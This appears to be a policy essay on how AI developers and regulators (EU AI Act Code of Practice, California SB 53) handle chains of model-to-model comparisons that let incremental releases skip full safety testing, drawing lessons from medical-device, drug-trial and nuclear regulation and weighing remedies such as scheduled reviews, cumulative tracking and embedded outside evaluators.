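OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and would not get a separate card, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025).

GPT-4.1 was clearly better than its predecessors at some tasks. Willison (2025) reported in *GPT-4.1* that the new models beat both GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 on coding benchmarks. OpenAI wrote in its own *GPT-4.1* that human graders preferred the new model's websites to GPT-4o's 80% of the time. OpenAI may have been comparing GPT-4.1 with its reasoning models, but the spokesperson named no reference model or measure, so nobody outside the company could check the classification.

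OpenAI later brought GPT-4.1 to paying ChatGPT users. TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT* reports that the company's head of safety systems said the model's safety considerations were substantial but different from those of a frontier model. OpenAI also opened a public page for its safety test results and promised to publish them more often.

The dispute was about what OpenAI should have told the public. A missing system card does not prove that the company skipped any tests. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 was also behind the company's best model, and Anthropic published a system card of more than 240 pages for it. A model behind the frontier may need less testing, but that is a weak reason to publish nothing, because readers need the results to judge whether the model really is behind.

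### How long the chains were

| Model | Reference | Developer's classification | Testing reported | What it showed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | Opus 4 | Not notably more capable | Voluntary automated tests | Small changes in both directions |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Exceeds it | Sabotage report, reviewed by METR | Below the AI research threshold, with less confidence than before |
| Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Does not advance the frontier | Automated weapons tests; alignment assessment | Mostly weaker, with two exceptions |
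| Opus 5 | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Does not advance the frontier | Automated weapons tests; alignment assessment; three protein-design runs | About equal on many tests |
| GPT-4.1 | None named | Not a frontier model | No system card | Better than GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 at coding |

Anthropic relied on another model's assessment for part of its assessments of two consecutive Opus releases, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. It may have done the same for Opus 4.7, since it also plotted that model as behind the frontier. But the reference model changed from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and Anthropic had judged both Mythos models against its thresholds. It also ran some dangerous-capability tests on every Opus model in the table.

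None of these releases is a clear case of a model going without review because of a chain of comparisons. Opus 5 comes closest. Anthropic skipped its most demanding tests on the grounds that the model was weaker than its reference model, although the two were about level on most of the published scores. A chain would begin if Anthropic used Opus 5 as the reference for a slightly better model and skipped those tests again.

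### Models that stay inside the company

System cards describe finished products and give little information about the versions staff used during training or the comparisons Anthropic made but did not publish. For competitive reasons, the company publishes only part of its measurements of how much AI speeds up its own research, although its verdict on automated research depends on these measurements.

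The August Risk Report revealed an unreleased system called Model 2, which Anthropic uses internally. thezvi reports that it is only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on Anthropic's capability index, a lead he equates to about a month of progress. But on a test of whether a model can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% against 50.3% for Mythos 5, a gain that matters a great deal to an AI company but barely shows up in the index.

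Anthropic described the jump to Model 2 as smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. That is true but not very reassuring, because the earlier jump was unusually large. The Next Web reports that Model 2 had not been through the full set of tests Anthropic runs before a release. Keeping a model in-house protects the public from misuse, but it protects much less against sabotage or runaway automated research, since both could begin inside the company.

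## Legal rules for modified and derived models

Developers can rewrite their own frameworks, but they must follow the laws that apply to modified models. The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on models "with systemic risk". A model falls into this group by default once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. Its provider, the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market, must test it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. From 2 August 2026, the European Commission can fine providers that fail to do this up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to its guidelines (European Commission, 2025).

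California's SB 53 requires companies that train models using more than 10^26 operations to publish information about them. Both sets of rules cover new and modified models, but they differ in how much a model may change before anyone has to act.

### Safe reference models in the EU Code

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes how a provider can show that it meets its duties. Providers can sign the Code or choose another adequate method. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory must identify the model's risks, test for them, decide whether they are acceptable, and add safeguards if they are not. It sends the results in a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models.

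A signatory can do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that simultaneously trains three models of different sizes, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If the company can show that Opus is safe and gives the other two similar safeguards, it can spend most of its effort on Opus.

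The Code grants less relief than this example suggests. The company must still do its own assessment of Sonnet and Haiku and report on them to the AI Office. It does not have to bring in outside evaluators before release, give them free access afterwards, publish a summary of the report, or update the report every six months. The relief therefore mostly removes outside scrutiny, which might have caught a mistaken comparison.

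A reference model has to meet three conditions:

- The signatory has completed the full process for it, found its risks acceptable and sent the AI Office its Model Report. Models already on the market when the Code came out in July 2025 do not need any of this.
- The signatory knows enough about its design, capabilities and safeguards. The Code takes this for granted if the signatory developed the model itself.
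- The signatory has no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The signatory then compares the new model with the reference model separately for each risk. The new model must not create a materially different way for harm to occur. It must not score higher than the reference model on any relevant quick benchmark, beyond a negligible margin of error. There must also be no known difference in design, behaviour, tools or safeguards that would materially increase the risk. The signatory may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk, but must leave a safety margin for measurement errors.

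These conditions avoid some of the weaknesses in developers' own rules. Every score counts, so a large gain in virology cannot be averaged away. An analysis of sabotage cannot clear a model for biological risk, although a literal reading of Anthropic's current policy would allow it to. The signatory also has to consider how it releases a model. To use the Code's exemption for a pair such as Opus 4.8 and the restricted Mythos Preview, a signatory would have to show that wider access did not materially increase the risk.

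### Whether the Code stops a chain

Suppose outside evaluators test model A. Model B is no better than A, so the company releases it without outside testing. Model C is slightly better than B. If B can serve as a reference model, the company can release C without outside testing too.

The Code does not make clear whether B qualifies. The company could argue that it completed the full process for B because it did everything the Code required for B. But Samwald and colleagues refer elsewhere to the "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full process, which implies that a model with an exemption has completed only some of it. Signatories must also interpret the Code in light of its aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. Both points favour comparing C with A, which would stop the chain.

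Even if B qualifies, capability would drift slowly. If the company treats a one-point gain on a benchmark as negligible, ten releases could add ten points. Outside testing could lapse over many releases, but the company would still test each model itself and compare the results with the risk levels in its framework.

The exception for older models is a clearer weakness. GPT-4.1 came out three months before the Code and had no system card, yet its age alone would satisfy the requirement for a completed assessment. This weakness matters less every year, because new frontier models easily outscore those from early 2025.

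If a reference model loses its status, the signatory has six months to find another one or do the work it had been allowed to skip. This rule deals with errors that pass from one model to the next. For example, Anthropic based its misalignment ratings for three later models on its estimate for Mythos Preview, so an error in that estimate could affect all three. But six months is a long time to keep selling a model after the reason for its exemption is gone.

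A comparison can also count against a model. In METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which is based mainly on the Code, a hypothetical developer presumes that a model has reached a dangerous level in biology if it performs about as well on relevant benchmarks as Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent or Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, whose developers had already added safeguards as a precaution. Because these three reference models are fixed, the developer cannot avoid the presumption by making a series of small improvements. Only new evidence, such as a laboratory trial, can overturn it.

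### Updating a Model Report

The European Commission's guidelines often treat a new version of a model as the same model. They count everything a provider does to a model after the start of its main pre-training run as part of that model's life, including work done after release. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm summary, describes this later work as "never a new model". Two releases built on one pre-training run could therefore be the same model, even if their scores differ widely. The requirement to finish the full process before putting a model on the market would apply to the first release. For later versions, the public would depend on the Code's rules for updating a Model Report.

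A signatory must repeat the process and update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its reasons for accepting the model's risks. It can reuse any earlier work that is still appropriate. Such grounds include further post-training, new tools, more computation per answer, a serious incident, and better testing methods that cast doubt on the original results. If the signatory changes the model deliberately, it must finish the update before releasing the change.

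Small changes can add up under this rule, because the signatory has to judge them against the reasons in its current report. As with Google's framework, much depends on how staff interpret "materially". The Code therefore also requires a signatory to send the AI Office an updated report on each of its most capable models at least every six months if the model's capabilities, tendencies, or access to tools and other resources have changed since the last report, even if the change is not material.

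The deadline has two other exceptions. The signatory can skip the update if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the current model is similarly safe or safer for every risk. Otherwise, the deadline limits how long changes can accumulate, no matter how many updates the signatory makes.

### The one-third rule

A different rule applies when another company modifies a model, such as a start-up that trains an open model further on medical data. The European Commission considers the start-up a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

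The Commission chose a relative limit because a given amount of extra training takes more compute on a larger model, so a fixed number of operations would be stricter for larger models. If a modifier does not know the original compute and cannot estimate it, the limit for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 operations. This can be much stricter than the relative limit. For a model that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, it is 11% of the original compute rather than a third.

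A start-up that becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk has to notify the Commission and has to assess and reduce the model's risks. When it documents the model's training, it only has to cover its own modification.

Suppose a model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train and is then modified four times, with each modification using 0.9 × 10^25 operations. One company may make all four modifications, or four companies may make one each, building on the previous version.

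| Modification | Share of original compute | Share of compute behind the version it started from | All modifications so far, as a share of original compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Second | 30% | 23% | 60% |
| Third | 30% | 19% | 90% |
| Fourth | 30% | 16% | 120% |

If each modification counts separately, none passes the one-third limit, even though the four together used more compute than the original training run. If they were added together, the total would pass the limit at the second modification. The guidelines compare "the modification" with "the original model" and contain no rule for adding up successive modifications. They also do not specify whether a modified model can become the "original" for the next company. If it can, the limit rises with each modification.

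The Commission could still act against a company that splits one large training run into four to stay under the one-third limit, because that figure is only indicative and the underlying test is whether the model has changed significantly. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the guidelines are not legally binding and that each case needs its own assessment. If four unrelated companies each modified the model in turn, it would be harder to hold the fourth responsible for the changes the other three made.

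The Commission's reasoning is also weaker for a series of modifications. The Commission argues that a company that exceeds the limit should take on the duties because the original provider cannot reasonably foresee such a large change. This implies that the provider can allow for smaller changes in its own assessment. That may be reasonable for one round of fine-tuning, but it is much less reasonable for four rounds by companies the provider has never dealt with.

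Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning can produce large gains with a tiny fraction of the original compute, so one-third is also a very high limit for a measure of capability. The Commission set it high so that most companies could adapt existing models without taking on a provider's duties. The limit is sensible for that purpose but a poor way to detect a dangerous new skill.

The guidelines do require a developer that builds on existing weights to include the compute that went into them when applying the separate threshold of 10^25 operations. If a model took 0.9 × 10^25 operations to train and another company adds 0.2 × 10^25, the total passes the threshold. But the modification uses only 22% of the original compute, so the second company would not normally count as a provider. The guidelines do not make clear who, if anyone, would then have to notify the Commission.

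### California and "substantially modified" models

California's SB 53 counts the original training run together with "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning" and similar work toward its threshold of 10^26 operations, according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database. Dividing the work into small steps doesn't change the total. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training, 1.5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, and another 1 × 10^25 for an update a few months later, the update takes the model over the threshold.

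Once a model crosses SB 53's threshold, every later version is above it too, so the threshold no longer helps to identify important changes. The developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. SB 53 does not define that phrase and leaves the decision largely to the biggest developers, which must explain in their published frameworks how they determine that a model has changed enough to need a new report.

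The law also does not specify which earlier version a developer should use for comparison. Unless its framework requires comparison with the last version that had a report, a developer can compare each version with the one immediately before it. A series of small updates may then never count as a substantial modification.

A transparency report may also contain little about safety. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists what every frontier developer must include, such as the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. Only large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. According to the National Law Review, these are companies that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

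California requires even large developers to summarise only the assessments they carried out under their own frameworks. If a company's framework allows it to skip assessing an updated model, the company will have little to report. The amount of testing therefore still depends mainly on the company's own triggers.

Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, a critical commentary, points out that the law clearly covers changes to a model by its original developer but is unclear about changes by others. The definition of a frontier developer partly resolves this, because it covers someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations. A start-up that fine-tunes an open frontier model with 10^24 operations of its own probably does not qualify. The original developer did not make or deploy the new version, so perhaps nobody has to report on it.

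### How OpenAI applies the two sets of rules

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both California's law and the EU Code. The company keeps it separate from its Preparedness Framework, which does not depend on legal compute thresholds. The Governance Framework does not define "substantially modified", and its rules for updating a report apply only to models subject to the EU AI Act. Readers therefore cannot tell from it when California's law would require a new transparency report for an improved GPT model.

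The document is also looser than the Code on several points.

| Subject | EU Code | OpenAI's document |
|---|---|---|
| Every six months, for the most capable models | Send an updated report | Decide whether to update the report |
| When no update is due | Capabilities, tendencies and access to tools or resources have not changed | Capabilities have not "materially" changed |
| Quick tests between full assessments | Run them at suitable trigger points, which the framework must describe and justify | "May from time to time" run them, for example when an updated model comes out |

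The most important difference is the word "materially" in OpenAI's wording. Under the Code, any change in capability since the last report makes an update due within six months, whereas OpenAI's staff must first decide that the change is large enough. Small changes would still add up, because OpenAI measures change from the last update, but the deadline now depends on the same kind of judgement it was supposed to be a safeguard for.

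OpenAI describes the document as a public summary of the framework it uses for the EU, and the full version may follow the Code more closely. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also calls for testing whenever a changed model could plausibly reach a threshold. But the public document is the company's official framework in California, so a fuller version elsewhere does not help readers there.

### What a fixed compute threshold can do

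A fixed compute threshold works well for deciding which companies the law should cover. It stays the same when a developer releases a new model, and staff who have become used to rapid progress cannot reinterpret it. Developers can also apply it before training, because they plan large training runs in advance. Under the EU guidelines, a provider must estimate the compute before pre-training starts and notify the Commission within two weeks if it expects to pass 10^25 FLOP. Developers cannot test for dangerous capabilities this early, because they do not yet have a model to test.

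The European Commission accepts compute estimates within 30%, so a developer that reports 0.9 × 10^25 operations may have used almost 1.2 × 10^25. Even so, these estimates are far more precise than current estimates of how quickly training methods improve.

The main weakness of a fixed threshold is that it doesn't adjust for those improvements. The table shows how much compute a developer would need to match a model trained with 10^26 operations, using two of the efficiency estimates discussed earlier.

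| Annual efficiency gain | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 10-fold | 10^25 | 10^24 | 10^23 |

A year after the release of a model trained with compute just above California's threshold, a developer could match it with less compute than the threshold and so not be subject to the law. The compute needed could fall below the EU's threshold after one to three years. Some leading models have already stayed under California's threshold. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, which is below the threshold, as were later models that used less than three times as much.

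Under the EU guidelines, the developer of a distilled model does not have to count the compute that trained the parent model, but does have to count the compute used to generate the training data, unless the data is public. A distilled model can therefore fall below the threshold even if its parent was far above it. New York's legislature tried to prevent this in the version of the RAISE Act that it passed in June 2025, before later amendments. That version also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million.

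A compute threshold can also cover too many models. As hardware gets cheaper, more companies will pass 10^25 FLOP with models that are well behind the frontier. In the EU, a provider can argue that such a model does not pose systemic risk, but it has to supply the evidence. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

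Lawmakers can also update the thresholds. California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions in SB 53 every year and may recommend changes. The Commission can change the EU's threshold to keep up with the state of the art, but this could tie the threshold to a moving frontier again. The AI Act defines the capabilities of concern as ones that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. If the Commission raised the threshold because the frontier had advanced, a model could lose its systemic-risk status without becoming any less dangerous.

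## Ways to limit cumulative change

Regulators of medical devices, drugs and nuclear plants have dealt with chains of comparisons for decades. Their experience shows how such chains fail and which rules control them, though none of these fields is quite like AI.

### Medical devices and their ancestors

Nearly all medical devices in the United States reach the market through the 510(k) route. The manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to an earlier one, called the predicate. The predicate may have reached the market the same way.

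In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013), Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced one troubled hip implant back through 95 devices. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, they concluded that the FDA had cleared the implant although nobody had ever shown it to be safe and effective. Australia's joint registry revealed that after nine months, patients with the implant were having repeat surgery unusually often, and the rate later got much worse. The researchers thought a clinical trial might have caught the problem.

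*Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* describes the general problem as a cycle in which each device differs slightly from its predicate in materials, power source or the part of the body it treats. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* examined 77 meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. A typical mesh cited one predicate but had 33 ancestors over about seven generations, and one mesh had 165. These counts are underestimates, because the researchers could not identify a device's predicates in 128 cases.

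A device can also inherit faults from its predicate. Kadakia, Dhruva and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, studied 156 devices that had a Class I recall, the most serious kind, between 2017 and 2021. They could trace the predicates of 127, according to Fierce Biotech's *A loophole in the FDA 510(k) clearance program grows family trees*, and 44.1% of these had a predicate that also had a Class I recall. Almost half of the 156 later served as predicates. Yale Daily News (2023) reports that devices with recalled predicates had 6.4 times the recall rate of other devices. Inherited faults may explain only part of this difference, since some types of device are riskier than others and manufacturers tend to cite a predicate of the same type.

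Manufacturers can still cite a voluntarily recalled device as a predicate unless the FDA ordered it off the market or a court found that it was misbranded, according to Infection Control Today. Medical Xpress' *Certain 510(k) medical device characteristics are associated with recalls* (2023) reports that a second group of researchers found more recalls among devices that cited several predicates, but still defended the 510(k) route because it encourages innovation and competition.

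The FDA has a better rule for manufacturers that modify their own devices. Under its guidance, they should compare each modified device with the version the agency most recently cleared, not with the latest modification. Small changes therefore add up until the manufacturer has to apply again. But the new application is usually another comparison with a predicate, so changes can still accumulate from one clearance to the next. Comparing an AI model with the last one that had a "full" assessment would fail in the same way if that assessment consisted mainly of a comparison.

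Unlike AI models, most new hip implants are meant to do the same job as the old ones. Hospitals can also discover a bad implant from a growing number of failures, but a model that could help cause a pandemic needs to be identified before it does harm. AI developers do have the advantage of being able to run a new test on an old model in an afternoon, whereas a manufacturer cannot quickly repeat years of experience with an old implant.

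### Biocreep in drug trials

A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new drug is at most slightly worse than an existing one. Researchers set the largest acceptable difference in advance. If each new drug kept only 80% of its predecessor's benefit, the fifth would have 33% of the original benefit (0.8⁵). Statisticians call this cumulative loss biocreep.

*Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (Everson-Stewart and Emerson, 2010) simulated series of trials and found that biocreep was rare unless the existing drug's effect changed from one trial to the next. For example, bacteria could become resistant to an antibiotic, and a new drug could then match it while doing very little. The result is less reassuring about gradual losses, because the study counted only drugs that were no better than a placebo and would have missed one that had lost half of the original benefit.

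The burden of proof in these trials helps to prevent biocreep because researchers have to rule out a loss larger than the margin. Under the usual statistical standard, a drug that is worse by exactly the margin passes only about 2.5% of the time. An AI developer that treats "no significant difference" as proof of similarity reverses this burden by assuming similarity unless tests show a difference.

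New drugs can be better or worse than old ones, but new frontier models are usually more capable than earlier ones, so the simulations do not suggest that chains are harmless in AI. Comparing each new drug with the best existing treatment makes biocreep less likely, although researchers do not have to do so. For an AI model, however, the most capable earlier model is the most lenient reference, because a new model is less likely to exceed it.

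### Small changes at nuclear plants

A US rule, 10 CFR 50.59, lets nuclear plant operators make some changes without approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Among other conditions, a change must not cause more than a "minimal" increase in the frequency or consequences of an accident covered by the plant's safety analysis. The operator compares each change with the latest version of that analysis, which includes earlier changes made under the same rule, so the baseline moves with each change.

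Under industry guidance that the commission has endorsed, an increase in the calculated radiation dose from an accident is minimal only if it is no more than 10% of the gap between the current dose and the legal limit. Suppose the limit is 25 units and the current dose is 5. The first change can add 2 units and the second only 1.8, because the gap has shrunk to 18. After ten changes of the maximum size, the dose is about 18. It can never reach 25, however many such changes the operator makes. The guidance also sets a ceiling for each type of accident, which can be lower than the legal limit.

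The rule for accident frequency is weaker because operators usually rely on engineering judgement. They do not have to count an increase if the uncertainty is too large to conclude that the frequency has changed. Several increases could therefore go unnoticed, as capability gains can when an exam is too short to distinguish two AI models.

The commission adds up small risks more directly when an operator requests approval based on a numerical risk estimate. An increase of less than one in a million per year in the chance of reactor core damage normally counts as very small. But forty such increases could add up to nearly 40 in a million per year, so in its guidance the commission asks operators to consider the cumulative effect of past changes.

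A developer could adopt the shrinking allowance by letting each release use up at most a tenth of the remaining distance to a dangerous capability. However, it would first have to measure that distance, and Anthropic gave up its numerical buffer because it could not measure it reliably. Nuclear engineers work with a limit in physical units and a known list of accidents, whereas a model can acquire a skill that is not on anyone's list.

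### Reviews by the calendar

The simplest remedy is to fully assess the newest model at fixed intervals. If effective compute grows by a factor of *G* each year, it grows by a factor of *G*^*t* between reviews *t* years apart.

If physical compute grows five-fold a year and better algorithms multiply that by three, the total is 15-fold. If post-training adds a factor of two, the total is 30-fold. The last column shows the growth if AI tools doubled the pace of progress from the 15-fold rate, so that two years' growth happened in one (15 × 15 = 225).

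| Time between reviews | 15-fold a year | 30-fold a year | 225-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 2.0× | 2.3× | 3.9× |
| Six months | 3.9× | 5.5× | 15× |
| Seven months | 4.9× | 7.3× | 24× |

At 15-fold growth, a six-month interval is about as strict as a four-fold trigger. The seven-month row includes a month to finish the assessment, because the models keep improving while the testers work.

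When reviews are due at fixed intervals, outsiders can check whether a developer has met a deadline, and staff cannot avoid a review by arguing that a model is too similar to the last one. Scheduled reviews also catch gains that a measure of compute would miss. But the schedule does not depend on how much a model has changed. The developer may have to reassess a model that has hardly improved, or may release a much better one the day after a review and not have to assess it until the next. Fixed intervals also give less protection if progress speeds up.

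The main drawback of shorter intervals is hurried testing, which was Anthropic's reason for moving from three months to six. Suppose a team can either do a six-month assessment that catches 90% of dangerous models or a three-month one that catches 70%. If later assessments can catch what earlier ones missed, the three-month schedule finds a dangerous model sooner, after an average of about 2.8 months compared with 3.7. But if testers keep making the same mistake, the three-month schedule never finds 30% of dangerous models, compared with 10% for the six-month schedule. The better schedule therefore depends on whether later tests repeat earlier mistakes, which a developer may not know.

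A company could also slow the growth between reviews. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposed legislation with a "speed limit" on AI systems improving their successors. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable frontier model to improve the next generation, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), and regulators could extend the wait. Anthropic is testing a 14-day version. During the wait, it can use the model for safety and security research if it has confirmed that internal use is safe.

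If each generation had to help build the next, a 90-day wait would allow about four generations a year, a 60-day wait six, and a 14-day wait 26. The wait limits how often a new generation can appear but not how large each advance can be. Its trigger is also relative. The proposal covers only models with a large increase in capability, and the Anthropic trial covers only models that advance the frontier. A series of modest improvements could therefore avoid the wait unless the company measured each model against a fixed baseline.

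### References that do not drift

A rule that compares each model with the last fully assessed one requires more frequent reviews when progress is faster. If capability grew smoothly, a fourfold trigger would require a review about every six months at 15-fold annual growth, every five months at 30-fold and every three months at 225-fold. The testers' workload would therefore be heaviest when progress was fastest, which is when a review is most useful but also when a company is most likely to rush it.

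To make this rule work, the developer has to keep the old model available and run new tests on it. It also has to define a full assessment by what the testers did, such as expert probing and trials with volunteers, rather than by the title of their report. It should make a separate comparison for each risk, as signatories to the EU Code do.

The record of recalled devices suggests that a developer should also be required to act when it discovers that the assessment of a reference model was wrong, by promptly reviewing every model that relied on that assessment. The EU Code allows six months for this, long enough for almost four-fold growth at the 15-fold annual rate. A shorter deadline would be sensible for the riskiest models, even if the developer first repeated only the tests that had failed.

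A fixed reference is harder to manipulate because the company does not choose a new one after each assessment. But after about six months at 15-fold growth, it triggers a review of nearly every new frontier model. If a company then makes ten releases a year and each full assessment takes a month, its testers will spend ten months of the year on assessments, including those of models that have barely changed.

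A fixed reference therefore works better as a trigger for less demanding responses than for full assessments. It can determine which models need a written risk analysis, as Opus 4.5 did for Anthropic's sabotage reports, or which ones a developer must presume dangerous. Replacing the reference once a year, after a full assessment, would keep the rule useful for longer. Between replacements, the developer would still have to assess every model above the trigger.

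### A running total of small changes

A developer can also add up the gains from successive releases. Factories use a method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, to notice when a machine is slowly going out of adjustment. One version is

Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + xₙ − k)

Here xₙ is the logarithm of the gain from the previous release to the new one, and k is an allowance for measurement noise. The total, S, starts at zero. When S reaches a limit, h, the developer fully assesses the newest model and resets S to zero. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the gains, so for a limit of four-fold growth, h is ln 4, or about 1.39.

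Suppose each release has three times the effective compute of the one before, so xₙ is ln 3, or about 1.10. The table shows the running total for three allowances.

| Allowance per release | First release | Second | Third | Fourth | Total growth at first review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 | 2.20, review | | | 9× |
| 2× (k = 0.69) | 0.41 | 0.81 | 1.22 | 1.62, review | 81× |
| 3× (k = 1.10) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No review |

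With no allowance, the second release triggers a review, as it would if the developer compared it directly with the last fully assessed model. A large allowance recreates the original problem, because steady growth then counts as normal. CUSUM's allowance suits a factory, where a well-adjusted machine should not drift, but a frontier developer expects its models to improve.

Some allowance can still be useful for frequent updates. Suppose each measurement of a gain has an independent error of about 20%. By a standard approximation, a series of updates with no real improvement would cause a needless review about once every 65 updates without an allowance, and about once every 6,500 with an allowance of k = 0.1. But that allowance would also cancel out real gains of 10% per update. With weekly updates, such gains would compound to 142-fold growth over a year, and without measurement error the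 total would stay at zero.

A developer should test the new model directly against the last fully assessed one where possible, because a single comparison has only one measurement error. A running total is more useful when an old test has become too easy and no single test can measure both models well. The developer can then link the two models through other models that share tests, as the Epoch index does. It should keep a separate total for each risk.

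### Light tests of every model

Every remedy described so far can miss a dangerous model if the developer measures change badly. Quick tests of every release against absolute thresholds help because they don't depend on comparison with an earlier model.

Suppose a company makes ten releases a year and one is dangerous. A light test that flags 90% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones would lead to an average of 2.7 full assessments a year instead of ten, two-thirds of them for harmless models. These false alarms are easier to tolerate if an alarm leads only to a closer look, because staff have less reason to raise the alarm threshold to avoid a pause.

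The test would still miss one dangerous model in ten. Outside researchers are cautious about how much even longer tests can show. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the AI safety group Redwood Research said it was very difficult to make sure that results are informative beyond the specific settings tested. Anka Reuel of Stanford University said evaluations were becoming less accurate as AI systems became more complex.

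A company could find blind spots by fully assessing a few releases chosen at random. If each release had an independent one-in-five chance of being chosen, the chance of ten in a row going without a full assessment would be about 11%. The company would also learn how often its light tests had been wrong. However, random selection is hard to plan around, and an unexpected month's delay to an important release would be expensive.

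### Outside evaluators who can order a review

Words such as "significantly" give a company's own staff a lot of discretion. Outside evaluators could limit that discretion if they knew enough about the company's models and could insist on a full assessment. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators permanent access, according to Nolan's *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026). The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that these embedded evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

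Later that month, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed a voluntary White House accord. Each promised to have an independent auditor or evaluator assess its safety practices.

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations, sets out five minimum conditions for such work. The evaluators should be independent, come from several organisations, be open about their methods, be protected from retaliation, and have the same access as the company's highly privileged employees. None of the conditions gives evaluators the power to order a review. But the letter calls for companies to let them speak to the board promptly and without filtering, so they could at least tell the board that a review was overdue.

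Anthropic has since given METR much of this access. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it wants outsiders to examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, to which METR can publicly object, but it cannot veto METR's findings.

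This should make a long chain of comparisons harder to hide. METR's staff could see results for unreleased models and check whether a system card rested on new tests or mainly on similarity to an earlier model. But the terms NDTV describes cover only what METR can see and publish, not what it can make Anthropic do. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the August Risk Report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

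OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other assessors, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, on 16 November. They can use some of the same internal resources as OpenAI's researchers, including source code, training data and model checkpoints, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises the company for often approving the individual assessors and choosing which employees they can interview. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell short of Altman's promise. (Mowshowitz is the blogger thezvi.)

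The agreements also do not fully cover cumulative change. In the first phase, METR's alignment assessment covers only OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, so it could miss the combined effect of several smaller runs. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, which is long enough to examine a model closely but too short to see much of a trend that takes a year. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, although OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential evidence. Apollo cannot publish information from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm it.

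Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations might achieve little if the findings have little influence on companies' decisions. A right to order a full assessment would give the findings more influence without letting outsiders decide whether to release a model. The legislation Amodei proposed would go further. According to Mynavi News, it would require government bodies or approved third parties to test and audit frontier developers, and it would let authorities block the release, training or internal use of a model if the risk was unacceptable.

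Outside evaluators with the right to order reviews may order too many, because a delay does not hurt them but the public may blame them for missing a danger. Limiting the number of orders per year and requiring a published reason for each would discourage this. Evaluators may also order too few, because companies still choose them and they may avoid unwelcome orders to keep their access. A regulator or an independent body could appoint and pay them instead.

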